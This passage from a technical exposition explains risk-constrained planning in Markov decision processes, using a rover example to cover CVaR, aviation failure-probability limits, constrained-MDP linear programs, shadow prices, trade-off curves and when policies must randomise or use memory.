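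CVaR_ε(X) = min over z of { z + E[max(X − z, 0)] / ε },

in which the best z is the value at risk, the loss that marks the start of the tail.

Suppose that reaching the goal costs 0, being stranded 1 and disaster 100. In the basic rover problem, the results are as follows.

| Route | Risk of disaster | CVaR, worst 5% | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge | 0.01 | 20.8 | 100 |
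| Shortcut | 0.03 | 60 | 100 |

On the Ridge, the worst 5% of cases are the 1% that end in disaster and another 4% in which the rover is stranded, so their mean cost is (0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = 20.8. If a disaster costs 10,000 instead of 100 because of the camp, the mean rises to 2,000.8, although the probability of disaster is still 0.01.

CVaR, in the last column, cannot distinguish between the Ridge and the Shortcut, although one is three times as risky as the other, because both always end in disaster in the worst 1% of cases. It ignores how far the probability of disaster exceeds ε. If every disaster has the same loss D and every other outcome has a loss of 0, CVaR equals D × P(disaster) / ε as long as the risk is at most ε, so limiting CVaR is equivalent to limiting the risk. CVaR adds something only when disasters differ in severity, and the designer then has to put a number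 on each, which a risk limit does not require.

The loss must also include the disaster. In the tank problem, Geibel and Wysotzki tested a learning method that is averse to low rewards, using a reward that depended only on the outflow. The method always chose the target outflow, however averse they made it. That policy earns a perfect reward every time, so it never risks a low reward, but it does nothing to keep the tank from overflowing.

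Ahmadi and colleagues plan with a nested version of CVaR, in which the agent computes the CVaR of the next step's CVaR, and so on to the end of the run. This keeps the agent's judgements consistent over time, but it can greatly exaggerate the risk from unlikely chains of events. Suppose that a disaster with loss D requires two mishaps in a row, each with probability 0.05. The total risk is 0.0025, and the ordinary CVaR for the worst 5% is 0.05D. In the nested version, the CVaR after the first mishap is D. That mishap has a 5% chance of happening, so the CVaR at the start is also D, and the agent treats a risk of one in 400 as if disaster were certain. Such caution may be useful if the probabilities are unreliable, and Ahmadi and colleagues report that risk-averse plans coped better with an uncertain environment in their simulated rover problem.

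### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation regulators set a separate probability limit for each severity of harm. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules for certifying large passenger aircraft require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on these rules, gives numerical limits for catastrophic failures and for the milder classes.

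| Class of failure | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The catastrophic limit applies to each failure condition separately. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators derived it from a target for all aircraft systems together. If systems caused a tenth of all accidents, they caused about four per ten million flight hours, and regulators aimed for fewer than one, which is a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Assuming a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill, the sum bound with equal allowances gives each a hundredth of that limit, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

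The period matters here too. In words, the FAA's standard is that nobody should expect the failure to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours would fly 60 million hours in total. Over those hours, a single failure condition exactly at the limit would cause 0.06 accidents on average, which fits the description, but a hundred such conditions would cause about six.

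The FAA generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a failure is extremely improbable, because the analysis is too uncertain, and it asks applicants to justify their assumptions and data. It also requires, with few exceptions, that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Like the procedure for δ = 0, this rule depends on what can happen, not on an estimate of how often it happens.

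## Imposing both requirements in a constrained Markov decision process

A designer who wants both success and safety can set a goal threshold and a risk limit together. Ono and colleagues give the example of a small automated aircraft that flies a passenger from Provincetown to Bedford via a scenic area. The flight must go as requested with probability at least 0.99, and the probability of entering a storm or a no-fly zone must be at most one in a million. If several flight plans meet both requirements, the passenger may want the one that uses the least fuel.

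In a constrained MDP, the planner optimises one expected total while keeping others within stated bounds. The probabilities of success and disaster are expected totals of indicator variables, so both requirements fit this form. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Eitan Altman's 1999 work with showing that the problem becomes a linear program when the planner solves for expected visit counts instead of action probabilities.

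### Expected visits as the unknowns

Suppose that in the extended problem the rover takes the Ridge with probability x and, if stranded, tries to free itself with probability z. The probability that it gets stranded on the Ridge, frees itself and reaches the goal is x × 0.09 × z × 0.90. Because x and z are multiplied, the goal probability is not a linear function of the policy. Using expected visits as the variables instead removes this product. If y(stranded, free) is the expected number of times the rover tries to free itself, these attempts add 0.90 × y(stranded, free) to the goal probability.

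Not every set of numbers can be a set of expected visits. The agent must leave each non-absorbing state as often as it arrives there, which gives one flow equation per state:

Σ_a y(s, a) = α(s) + Σ_s′,a′ p(s | s′, a′) × y(s′, a′).

Here α(s) is the probability of starting in s. The left side is the expected number of departures from s, and the right side is the expected number of arrivals, including the start. Absorbing states need no equation, because the run ends when the agent enters one.

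The agent enters an absorbing state at most once, so the expected number of entries equals the probability of entry. Both probabilities are therefore linear sums:

- P(goal) = Σ_s,a y(s, a) × p(goal | s, a);
- P(disaster) = Σ_s,a y(s, a) × p(disaster | s, a).

The linear program maximises the first sum while keeping the second at or below δ, subject to the flow equations and to y(s, a) ≥ 0. To turn the solution into a policy, the planner divides the visits to each action by all visits to its state:

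probability of a in s = y(s, a) / Σ_a′ y(s, a′).

If the denominator is 0, the agent never reaches s and any action will do.

The resulting policy is stationary, and a policy with memory cannot do better, provided that the targets are absorbing and each requirement is to reach some target with at least a stated probability. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) prove this in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. The combinations of probabilities that stationary policies achieve form a convex set. If a policy with memory achieved a combination that no stationary policy could match, some weighted sum of the probabilities would therefore be higher under that policy than under any stationary one. This is impossible because such a sum is an expected total reward, which some deterministic stationary policy always maximises.

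The theorem covers a risk limit if every run ends, because avoiding disaster then means reaching another ending. For the rover, a risk of at most 0.01 is the same as a probability of at least 0.99 of reaching the goal or a harmless end.

### The rover's two programs

The basic problem has a single decision, so the expected visits are just the probabilities of the three routes. The program is to maximise

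0.80 y(Road) + 0.90 y(Ridge) + 0.97 y(Shortcut),

subject to

- y(Road) + y(Ridge) + y(Shortcut) = 1;
- 0.01 y(Ridge) + 0.03 y(Shortcut) ≤ δ.

Let δ = 0.005. Compared with the Road, the Ridge brings 10 extra successes per disaster and the Shortcut about 5.7, so the rover should use its whole risk allowance on the Ridge. It takes the Ridge half the time and the Road the other half, which gives a goal probability of 0.85 and a risk of exactly 0.005.

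In the extended problem, the rover gets stranded on 20% of Road trips and 9% of Ridge trips, so there is a second flow equation:

y(call) + y(free) = 0.20 y(Road) + 0.09 y(Ridge).

Attempts to break free add 0.90 y(free) to the goal probability and 0.10 y(free) to the risk. With δ = 0.0145, the solution is as follows.

| State | Action | Expected visits | Probability in that state |
|---|---|---|---|
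| Start | Road | 0 | 0 |
| Start | Ridge | 1 | 1 |
| Start | Shortcut | 0 | 0 |
| Stranded | Call for help | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| Stranded | Free itself | 0.045 | 0.5 |

The rover always takes the Ridge and, if stranded, tries to free itself half the time. Its goal probability is 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.045 = 0.9405, and its risk is 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.045 = 0.0145.

This policy is right only for a rover that begins in the start state. A rover that began the mission stranded would face a risk of 0.05 under the same policy, more than three times the limit. An unconstrained planner can find one policy that is best from every state, but here the starting probabilities α(s) are part of the program, so a different α may require a different policy.

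### Runs that never end

The linear program can be used without modification if every policy eventually ends the run with probability 1, because all expected visit counts are then finite and every policy corresponds to a solution of the flow equations.

The two camps show what can go wrong otherwise. For a rover that starts at camp A, where the crossing leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to disaster with probability 0.1, the flow equations are

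- y(A, cross) + y(A, drive) = 1 + y(B, drive);
- y(B, drive) = y(A, drive).

Together they imply that y(A, cross) = 1, so every solution describes a rover that eventually attempts the crossing and has a risk of 0.1. If the risk limit is 0.05, the program has no solution. Yet some policies do meet that limit. A rover that shuttles between the camps forever has a risk of 0. One that tosses a coin at the start to choose between shuttling and crossing has a goal probability of 0.45 and a risk of 0.05. The program excludes these policies because they involve infinitely many visits.

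Discounting keeps every visit count finite. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets out the discounted program, in which the flow equation multiplies arrivals from other states by γ. However, the limit then applies to a discounted probability of disaster, which understates the true one. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* extends the undiscounted program to models with loops, provided every step has a positive cost. Looping forever then has infinite cost, so a planner that minimises cost avoids it. This does not rule out endless loops when the planner considers only the probabilities of goal and disaster, because step costs are not part of its objective.

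Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, use no discount and don't assume that runs end. Like Etessami and colleagues, they first discard the states from which the agent can't reach any target. From every remaining state, an agent that would otherwise loop forever can head for a target instead, and this cannot lower its probability of reaching any target. The argument is sound when the designer wants every target, but it fails when the only way out of the loop may lead to disaster, as at camp A.

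Omidi and colleagues instead change the program to count the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state, which stays finite even if the agent waits forever. The simplest remedy is often to give the rover an explicit action that parks it permanently. With this action at camp A, the program returns y(A, cross) = y(A, park) = 0.5, which matches the coin toss.

### Requirements that no policy can meet together

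Suppose the designer of the basic rover wants p = 0.85 and δ = 0.001. Each requirement can be met on its own, since the Shortcut succeeds with probability 0.97 and the Road has no risk. But no policy meets both, because a risk limit of 0.001 lets the rover take the Ridge only one time in ten, for a goal probability of 0.90 × 0.1 + 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.81.

A short proof bounds the goal probability without solving the program. P(goal) − 10 × P(disaster) is 0.80 for the Road, 0.80 for the Ridge and 0.67 for the Shortcut, so it is at most 0.80 for any mixture of them. A policy with a disaster risk of at most 0.001 therefore has a goal probability of at most 0.80 + 10 × 0.001 = 0.81.

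The designer could lower p to 0.81, raise δ to 0.005, or relax both, for instance to p = 0.83 and δ = 0.003. Improving the rover may also help, but the ability to free itself when stranded makes no difference here. Breaking free brings only 9 successes per disaster, so at this limit the best use of the risk allowance is still an occasional trip by the Ridge.

Algorithms differ in how they handle an infeasible limit. Xuan and Wang's algorithm reports that the problem is infeasible and stops. The method in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* finds the policies with the least risk and maximises the payoff among them. In the rover problem with a broken radio, the least achievable risk is 0.019. If the limit were 0.01, the first algorithm would return no plan, and the second would send the rover along the Ridge at nearly twice the permitted risk.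 The second response is reasonable for an agent that is already in danger and has to act, but for a mission that hasn't launched, it treats the limit as a preference rather than a requirement.

### The multiplier as a price of risk

The number 10 in the infeasibility proof is a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the best achievable goal probability rises per unit of additional risk allowance. So raising δ from 0.005 to 0.006 increases the rover's goal probability from 0.85 to 0.86. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* identifies such a multiplier with what economists call the shadow price in problems of allocating scarce resources.

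The multiplier comes from a second linear program, the dual. For any price λ ≥ 0 and any policy within the limit,

P(goal) ≤ P(goal) + λ × (δ − P(disaster)),

because the added term is not negative. If the planner maximises the right side over all policies, including those that break the limit, it gets an upper bound on what a policy within the limit can achieve. This maximisation is an ordinary planning problem with a disaster penalty of λ. For δ = 0.005, the bounds are as follows.

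| λ | Best P(goal) − λ P(disaster) | Upper bound on goal probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The dual program minimises the bound over λ. Here the minimum is at λ = 10, where the bound equals the half-and-half policy's goal probability. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) proves that, under suitable conditions, the two programs have the same optimal value, even with infinitely many states. A planner that has solved both can therefore show that its policy is optimal.

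A disaster penalty of 10 is also the point at which an agent that maximises expected utility switches from the Ridge to the Road. At that penalty, both routes and every mixture of them have an expected total of 0.80, so the agent is indifferent among them and the penalty alone does not select the half-and-half policy. If the agent breaks the tie in favour of the Ridge, its risk is 0.01, twice the limit. If it always takes the Road, its goal probability is 0.05 lower than under the even mixture. The risk limit fixes the proportions, because an optimal policy must have a risk equal to the limit whenever the multiplier is positive, and only the even mixture has a risk of exactly 0.005. The same indifference arises in learning algorithms that adjust the multiplier during training.

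In the extended problem with δ = 0.0145, the multiplier is 9. At that penalty, a stranded rover scores 0 whether it calls for help or tries to free itself (0.90 − 0.10 × 9 = 0). The rover randomises only between these two actions. At the start it always takes the Ridge, which scores 0.81, against 0.80 for the Road and 0.70 for the Shortcut.

The designer can use the multiplier to check the limit. With δ = 0.005, the rover turns down extra risk that would bring almost ten successes per disaster. A designer who believes that a disaster is as bad as five successes are good has set the limit too low, and one who believes that it is as bad as twenty are good should not allow any risk here. A very small multiplier is also a warning, because a planner that maximises the goal probability uses up the risk allowance even if this gains almost nothing. If the Shortcut were closed and the Road succeeded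 with probability 0.8999 instead of 0.80, the multiplier would be at most 0.01, but a rover with a limit of 0.01 would still take the Ridge every time, risking one disaster in a hundred trips for one extra success in ten thousand.

### The trade-off curve

Solving the program for every possible risk limit δ gives a curve of the best goal probability plotted against δ. For the basic rover, the curve starts at 0.80, the Road's goal probability, when the limit is 0. It rises in a straight line to 0.90 at a limit of 0.01, where the rover always takes the Ridge, and then less steeply to 0.97 at 0.03, where it always takes the Shortcut. From there it is flat, because no policy succeeds more often. A pair of requirements is feasible if and only if its point lies on or below the curve.

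The segments have slopes of 10, 3.5 and 0, in that order, and each slope is the multiplier on its segment. At the corner where δ = 0.01, any multiplier from 3.5 to 10 is valid, and a maximiser takes the Ridge for any penalty in the same range. Setting a limit can select any point on the curve, including points between the corners that a penalty selects.

In the extended problem, the curve has the same first segment, then rises with slope 9 to a goal probability of 0.981 at a limit of 0.019. Being able to break free therefore helps only a designer who accepts a risk above 0.01. The Shortcut lies below this curve, so no sensible policy uses it.

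The curve always bends this way, with the largest gains from the first units of risk. If a planner can achieve two points, it can achieve any point between them by choosing at random between the two policies, so the curve never falls below a straight line joining two of its points. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) uses this property to trace the curve without the linear program. The method repeatedly maximises weighted sums of the objectives by value iteration, and each result either adds a point or shows that part of the curve is complete.

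For the rover, such a search could begin with the highest goal probability (the Shortcut) and the lowest risk (the Road). The line between these two points has a slope of about 5.7, so the planner next maximises the expected total with a disaster penalty of 5.7. This gives the Ridge, which lies above the line. The planner then tries penalties of 10 and 3.5, the slopes of the lines joining the Ridge to the other two points. It finds nothing better, so the curve is complete after five ordinary planning problems.

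Forejt and colleagues report that their method was up to 150 times as fast as linear programming and handled models more than ten times as large. It also deals easily with limits on the first k steps, for which a linear program would need a separate copy of each state for every step. The main practical obstacle to linear programming is the number of states, because the program has one unknown for every action in every state. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* mentions an earlier method that solved linear programs over the whole state space and whose largest published test problem had 752 states. The paper's own method solves a linear program over only a small sample of possible futures. It handled about 6.5 million states, but no longer guarantees that the policy meets the limit.

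Xuan and Wang compute a full trade-off curve for an agent on a four-by-five grid. The agent maximises its probability of visiting cell A and then cell B, subject to visiting cell C with probability at least τ. B and C each lie at the end of a narrow corridor, where each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in a barrier that the agent can never leave. Reaching C takes two such moves, so the highest feasible τ is 0.8² = 0.64. An agent that visits B first needs seven risky moves to reach C: two into B's corridor, three out and two into C's. It succeeds with probability 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, so any τ up to that value doesn't lower the best achievable probability of visiting A and then B. For τ between 0.21 and 0.64, the agent has to accept a lower probability of reaching B.

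The computed policy randomises only in the cell where the agent chooses which corridor to visit first. Raising τ changes the odds of that choice but no other action. Each linear program took about 0.002 seconds to solve on a desktop computer, so the designer could look at the whole curve before choosing τ.

### What to optimise

A designer can maximise the goal probability under a risk limit, minimise the risk under a goal threshold, or impose both requirements and optimise something else. Forejt and colleagues call these numerical queries. They call it an achievability query when the designer asks only whether some policy meets all the requirements, and a Pareto query when the designer asks for the whole Pareto curve.

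For the basic rover, maximising the goal probability with δ = 0.005 and minimising the risk with p = 0.85 give the same half-and-half policy. The two instructions give different policies if the Ridge turns out to be safer or more dangerous than expected, so it matters which one a designer fixes in advance.

| Risk on the Ridge | Best goal probability with δ = 0.005 | Least risk with p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
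| 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.005 |
| 0.02 | 0.828 | 0.0088 |

With a fixed risk limit, the risk stays at 0.005 and the goal probability changes. With a fixed goal threshold, the mission succeeds as often as before, but disasters become more frequent if the terrain turns out to be worse than expected. The risk limit suits a designer who must answer to others for the harm a disaster would cause. The goal threshold suits one who has promised a service and would accept more danger to deliver it, though this is seldom appropriate if the danger falls on other people.

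The last option is useful when both probabilities only have to meet a threshold. Suppose that a trip takes 10 hours by the Road, 8 by the Ridge and 2 by the Shortcut, whatever the outcome, and that the designer wants the shortest average trip with p = 0.87 and δ = 0.01. The Ridge meets both requirements and takes 8 hours. The linear program finds a faster mixture that takes the Road on 6 trips out of 13, the Ridge on 4 and the Shortcut on 3. This mixture just meets both requirements and averages about 7.5 hours. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that K constraints never require a mixture of more than K + 1 deterministic policies, so two constraints never require more than the three used here.

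Saving half an hour may not be worth having to explain why the rover takes the Shortcut on nearly a quarter of its trips. The objective does not reward staying clear of either limit, so for this small saving the planner accepts a goal probability 0.03 lower than that of always taking the Ridge. A designer who would rather keep the higher goal probability can raise p or give goal probability some weight in the objective.

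Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, minimises cost while keeping the probability of failure below a threshold, because requiring the highest possible goal probability may make a planner too conservative. He counts every run that misses the goal as a failure, so his constraint sets a minimum goal probability rather than a risk limit. To make the problem easier to solve, he replaces the failure probability with a discounted total that adds (1 − γ)γᵗ for each step t at which the agent has not yet reached the goal. This total is 1 for a run that never reaches the goal and 1 − γᵀ for a run that reaches it after T steps.

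This total is never less than the true probability of failure, so a policy that keeps the total within the limit also keeps the true probability within it. Otsubo's method is therefore conservative, and sometimes overestimates the probability of failure by a lot. With γ = 0.99, it gives a 9.6% probability of failure for a policy that always succeeds after ten steps. The error shrinks as γ approaches 1.

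### Many requirements at once

A designer may have more than two requirements, and they may concern the order of events as well as where a run ends. Etessami and colleagues consider any number of temporal-logic requirements, each with its own probability. In one of their examples, a server has two clients, and every request from each client should eventually get a response. Giving priority to one client may make it harder to serve the other, so the designer has to work out which pairs of probabilities can be achieved together.

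Their algorithm combines the MDP with automata that track each requirement, then turns the problem into one of reaching absorbing states. From some states of the combined model, the agent can satisfy a certain set of requirements with probability 1. In each of these states, the algorithm adds an action that commits the agent to doing so and leads to a new absorbing state. At camp A, for example, the rover can avoid disaster for certain by shuttling forever, so the algorithm adds an action for settling into that routine. This action serves the same purpose as the parking action, but the designer does not have to think of it. The linear program then finds how often the agent should take each action, including the new ones.

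For a fixed set of requirements, the running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP. It can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas, even for a single formula, but in practice the formulas are usually short and the model large. If every requirement is only that a probability equal 1 or exceed 0, the algorithm needs no linear program. Like the procedure for δ = 0, it checks only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are.

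Computing an exact trade-off curve is harder than computing a single point on it. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs with n states whose curve for just two goals has at least n^(c log n) corners, for some constant c > 0, which grows faster than any polynomial in n. The construction starts from road networks in which every road has two costs, such as time and money, and a huge number of routes are each the best for some weighting of the two. Each step along a route gives the agent a small chance of reaching either goal, and lower costs give a better chance. Each of those best routes becomes a corner of the curve.

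The remedy is to approximate the curve with a list of achievable combinations, chosen so that every achievable combination is at most 1 + ε times some entry in the list, in every coordinate. Computing the list takes time polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε. The approximation works well for goal probabilities but can be too coarse for small risks, because the factor applies to the probability of staying safe. With ε = 0.01, the list may contain a policy that is safe with probability 0.986 in place of one that is safe with probability 0.995, although its risk is nearly three times as high. To tell such policies apart, the designer needs an ε well below the risk limit, so a limit of one in a million requires 1/ε to be larger than a million. A designer who already knows both p and δ can instead solve the exact program for that one pair.

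### Expected costs and the probability of disaster

The linear program can limit the probability of disaster even though, as Ono and colleagues object, constrained MDPs bound only expected costs. The cost here is the number of entries into disaster, and if disaster is absorbing, the expected number of entries equals the probability of disaster. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* accordingly treats planning under a risk limit as a special case of the constrained MDP.

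If the agent can leave the disastrous state, as the rover can leave the protected area, the program needs the yes-or-no marker of past entry, which makes two copies of every state. The constraint is then

Σ y(s, a) × p(area | s, a) ≤ δ,

where the sum covers only the copies in which the rover has not yet entered the area. The price is at most twice as many states.

The marker does not change what the agent can achieve. It can always be worked out from the history of states and actions, so every policy in the original model has a counterpart in the enlarged one that visits the same states with the same probabilities. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) uses a similar record of the past to turn a joint limit into a constrained MDP.

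Costs that build up gradually, such as fuel use, require adding more to the state. To limit the probability that the rover runs out of fuel, the modeller has to include the fuel level in the state and label an empty tank as disastrous. With a hundred possible fuel levels, the model has about a hundred times as many states.

Ono and colleagues have a stronger reason for avoiding MDPs, because their aircraft move through continuous space. The linear program needs a finite list of states, so the modeller would have to divide positions and velocities into small intervals. A vehicle moving in two dimensions has two coordinates for position and two for velocity, so dividing each into a hundred intervals gives 100 million states. Keeping track of fuel or past events would add more.

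## Policies that must randomise or commit at the start

With p = 0.85 and δ = 0.005, the only acceptable policy for the basic rover is to toss a fair coin between the Ridge and the Road. Every deterministic policy fails. The Road has no risk but succeeds only 80% of the time. The Ridge and the Shortcut succeed often enough, but their risks are 0.01 and 0.03. Letting a stranded rover free itself doesn't help, because every deterministic policy that allows this has a risk of at least 0.019.

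A single requirement on the probability of success or disaster never makes randomisation necessary, because some deterministic policy always does at least as well as a randomised one on that probability. But the deterministic policy that does as well on success may not be the one that does as well on risk. Here the Ridge has a higher probability of success than the coin toss and the Road has a lower risk of disaster, but neither route beats the coin toss on both.

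### An agent that can wait for ever

The rover visits its start state only once, so its coin toss is a stationary policy. Omidi and colleagues show that stationary policies can fail badly when the agent can delay its decision. In their example, the agent can wait, which changes nothing, or try. For one value of their parameter, each try leads to the goal with probability 0.09, to disaster with probability 0.01, and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. An agent that keeps trying therefore reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and meets disaster with probability 0.1, which is above the risk limit of 0.09.

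Suppose that a stationary policy tries with probability q at every step. The probability that nothing has happened after n steps is

(1 − 0.1q)ⁿ,

which tends to 0 for every q above 0. The run is therefore certain to end in a successful try or a disaster, and the total risk is 0.1 however small q is. Lowering q postpones disaster without making it less likely. The only stationary policy within the limit is to wait for ever, which never reaches the goal.

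A lottery over policies does much better. At the start, the agent decides with probability 0.9 to keep trying until something happens, and otherwise to wait for ever. Its risk is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and its goal probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Omidi and colleagues prove that the gap in goal probability between the two kinds of policy can be arbitrarily close to 1. If persistent trying had a risk of 0.01 and the limit were 0.0099, the lottery would reach the goal with probability 0.98, while a stationary policy within the limit still could not reach it.

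The agent needs memory more than randomness here. Trying 21 times and then waiting for ever is a deterministic policy with a risk of 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²¹), or about 0.089, and a goal probability of about 0.80. A 22nd try would push the risk just over the limit, but making that try with probability 0.86 raises the goal probability to 0.81. A Markov policy, which knows how many steps have passed, can also imitate the lottery. If nothing has happened yet, it tries with probability 0.90 at the first step, 0.76 at the 11th, 0.52 at the 21st and 0.04 at the 51st. These probabilities fall so fast that the agent may never try again, which is impossible with a constant q.

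In some problems an agent can delay a task by acting with only a small probability at each step, because a small chance repeated forever becomes a certainty. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that must reach a target with probability 1. Moving there costs 1 and waiting is free, but later costs count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that moves with probability 0.01 at each step has an expected discounted cost of 0.092, and one that moves with probability 0.001 has a cost of about 0.010. Any positive probability meets the requirement and lowering it always reduces the cost, so no policy is optimal. A near-optimal stationary policy always exists, but it may put off the task for thousands of steps. Setting a deadline or removing the discount would prevent this.

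### An action for stopping

A stationary policy can match the lottery if the model includes a "stop" action that leads to a harmless absorbing state. At each step, the agent stops with probability 1/91 and tries otherwise. The probability that the agent tries and the try ends the run is 90/91 × 0.1 = 9/91, nine times the probability of stopping. Nine runs in ten therefore end through a try, which gives a goal probability of 0.81 and a risk of 0.09.

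Unlike waiting, stopping is irreversible. An agent that waits faces the same choice at the next step, and a stationary policy makes that choice afresh each time. Once the agent has stopped, its state records the decision, so the policy doesn't have to. A rover that can obey an instruction never to move again behaves the same whether the model has a stop action or only a wait action, but the planner can express that behaviour as a stationary policy only if the model has a stop action.

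Omidi and colleagues also test a ship that must reach a port in a random wind without hitting an island or leaving the river. The ship can anchor in one patch of shallow water, which holds it in place for one step at a time. The best policies have these outcomes.

| Risk limit | Reaches port | Anchors for ever | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.867 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.401 | 0.449 | 0.15 |
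| 0.35 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.331 |

The ship achieves these figures by following one stationary policy and then switching permanently to another at a random moment. Omidi and colleagues call this a lottery too, although the switch may come in the middle of a run. In a smaller example with six states and a risk limit of 0.15, the first policy has a goal probability of 0.59 and a risk of 0.19, and the second has a goal probability of 0.38 and a risk of 0.04. Switching from the first to the second at random gives a goal probability of 0.54 and a risk of exactly 0.15. Choosing one policy at random at the start, with probability 0.74 for the first, would give the same figures.

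For the ship, Omidi and colleagues compared the switching policy with a stationary policy built from the same linear program, at 12 risk limits. The two policies were equally likely to reach port at three limits, and the switching policy was 0.3% to 16% more likely to reach it at the other nine. The largest difference was at a limit of about 0.068, where the switching policy reached port with probability 0.160 and the stationary policy with probability 0.138. These figures may overstate the disadvantage of using a stationary policy, because the one they tested was not necessarily the best. If the ship could anchor permanently, some stationary policy would match the switching policy, since every run would end in port, at anchor or in disaster.

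### Which requirements need memory

These examples are consistent with the theorem of Etessami and colleagues that stationary policies, possibly randomised, suffice for several requirements at once, because that theorem concerns lower bounds on the probability of reaching absorbing targets. Waiting never helps an agent reach a target, so an agent with only such requirements loses nothing if repeating a small chance of trying makes it certain to try eventually. But waiting does help an agent stay within an upper limit on the probability of disaster.

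Restating the limit as a lower bound of 0.91 on the probability of avoiding disaster is not enough to make the theorem apply. Unlike reaching a target, avoiding disaster is never complete unless the agent can enter a safe absorbing state. A stop action gives the agent such a state, and the theorem then applies.

Lower bounds can cause the same difficulty when the tasks have no end. In an example from Etessami and colleagues, an agent must have some chance of visiting place A forever and some chance of visiting place B forever, but it cannot return from B to A. A stationary policy that sometimes leaves A is certain to leave eventually, so its probability of visiting A forever is 0. An agent that tosses a coin on its first visit to A to decide whether to leave or stay permanently achieves each outcome with probability 0.5.

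*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) connects these cases. In the table, all targets and disasters are absorbing except in the last row.

| What the agent must do | Is one stationary policy enough? | Is a lottery over deterministic stationary policies enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the goal probability | Yes, a deterministic one | Yes |
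| Do so while reaching another target with a stated probability | Yes, possibly a randomised one | Yes |
| Do so within a risk limit | Not always | Yes |
| Keep visiting one place, and another with a stated probability | Not always | Not always |

The last row covers an agent that has to keep servicing some sites and keep returning to a charging station. Suppose it chooses between a site and the station at a crossroads, and comes back to the crossroads after each visit. A deterministic stationary policy always makes the same choice, so it never visits one of the two places, and a lottery over such policies only determines which one. Alternating between the two places satisfies both requirements with certainty.

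Wagner and colleagues prove that if some policy meets the requirement, a lottery over two stationary policies, which may themselves randomise, is optimal. Two deterministic stationary policies suffice if the state includes one extra bit that records which place the agent visited last. Where the agent can move among a group of states for ever, the proof merges the group into a single state and adds a "stay" action that commits the agent to remaining there. Every run in the merged model then ends, so the problem is again one of reaching targets.

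An agent with more requirements may need a lottery over more policies. In *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, Main and Randour (2025) prove that if all expected totals are finite, a lottery over finitely many deterministic policies can match any combination of these expected totals that a policy can achieve. The deterministic policies may need memory.

A policy may also need memory when the agent can pass through a target and carry on. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two targets. A deterministic stationary policy can either reach both targets with probability 0.7, or reach one with certainty and never reach the other. A deterministic policy that changes its action after the first visit to a particular state reaches one target with certainty and the other with probability 0.8.

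If the risk of disaster has to be 0, the agent doesn't need to randomise or remember its history. The planner discards every action that could lead to disaster, as in the procedure of Dimitrova and colleagues, and then maximises the goal probability using the remaining actions. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (2024) restates the standard result that some deterministic stationary policy achieves this maximum from every state.

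### Risk before and after the draw

A lottery may seem only to evade the limit, because individual runs can still exceed it. When the rover's coin selects the Ridge, its risk is 0.01, twice the limit. In the waiting example, nine runs out of ten have a risk of 0.1, although the limit is 0.09.

The usual reply is that the designer set the limit before the draw, when the probability of disaster is within it. Any risk is an average over things nobody knows yet. If the Ridge is more dangerous in a strong wind, its risk of 0.01 is an average over windy and calm days, and nobody would conclude that it breaks a limit of 0.01 because some days are windy.

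The reply is correct about what the limit requires, but a coin toss differs from the wind because the rover learns the result while it can still take the Road. A supervisor who applied the same limit again at that point would forbid the Ridge. The reply also assumes that the toss is binding. If an operator who is disappointed with the Road keeps tossing until the coin selects the Ridge, the rover's risk is 0.01.

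A designer who finds the objection convincing can require every policy in the lottery to meet the limit on its own. For the rover, only the Road qualifies, so the goal probability falls from 0.85 to 0.80 and the rover misses its goal threshold. In the waiting example, trying 21 times and then giving up involves no random draw, stays within the limit and lowers the goal probability by less than 0.01. The remaining risk also falls with each failed attempt, because fewer attempts are left.

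### One mission or a fleet

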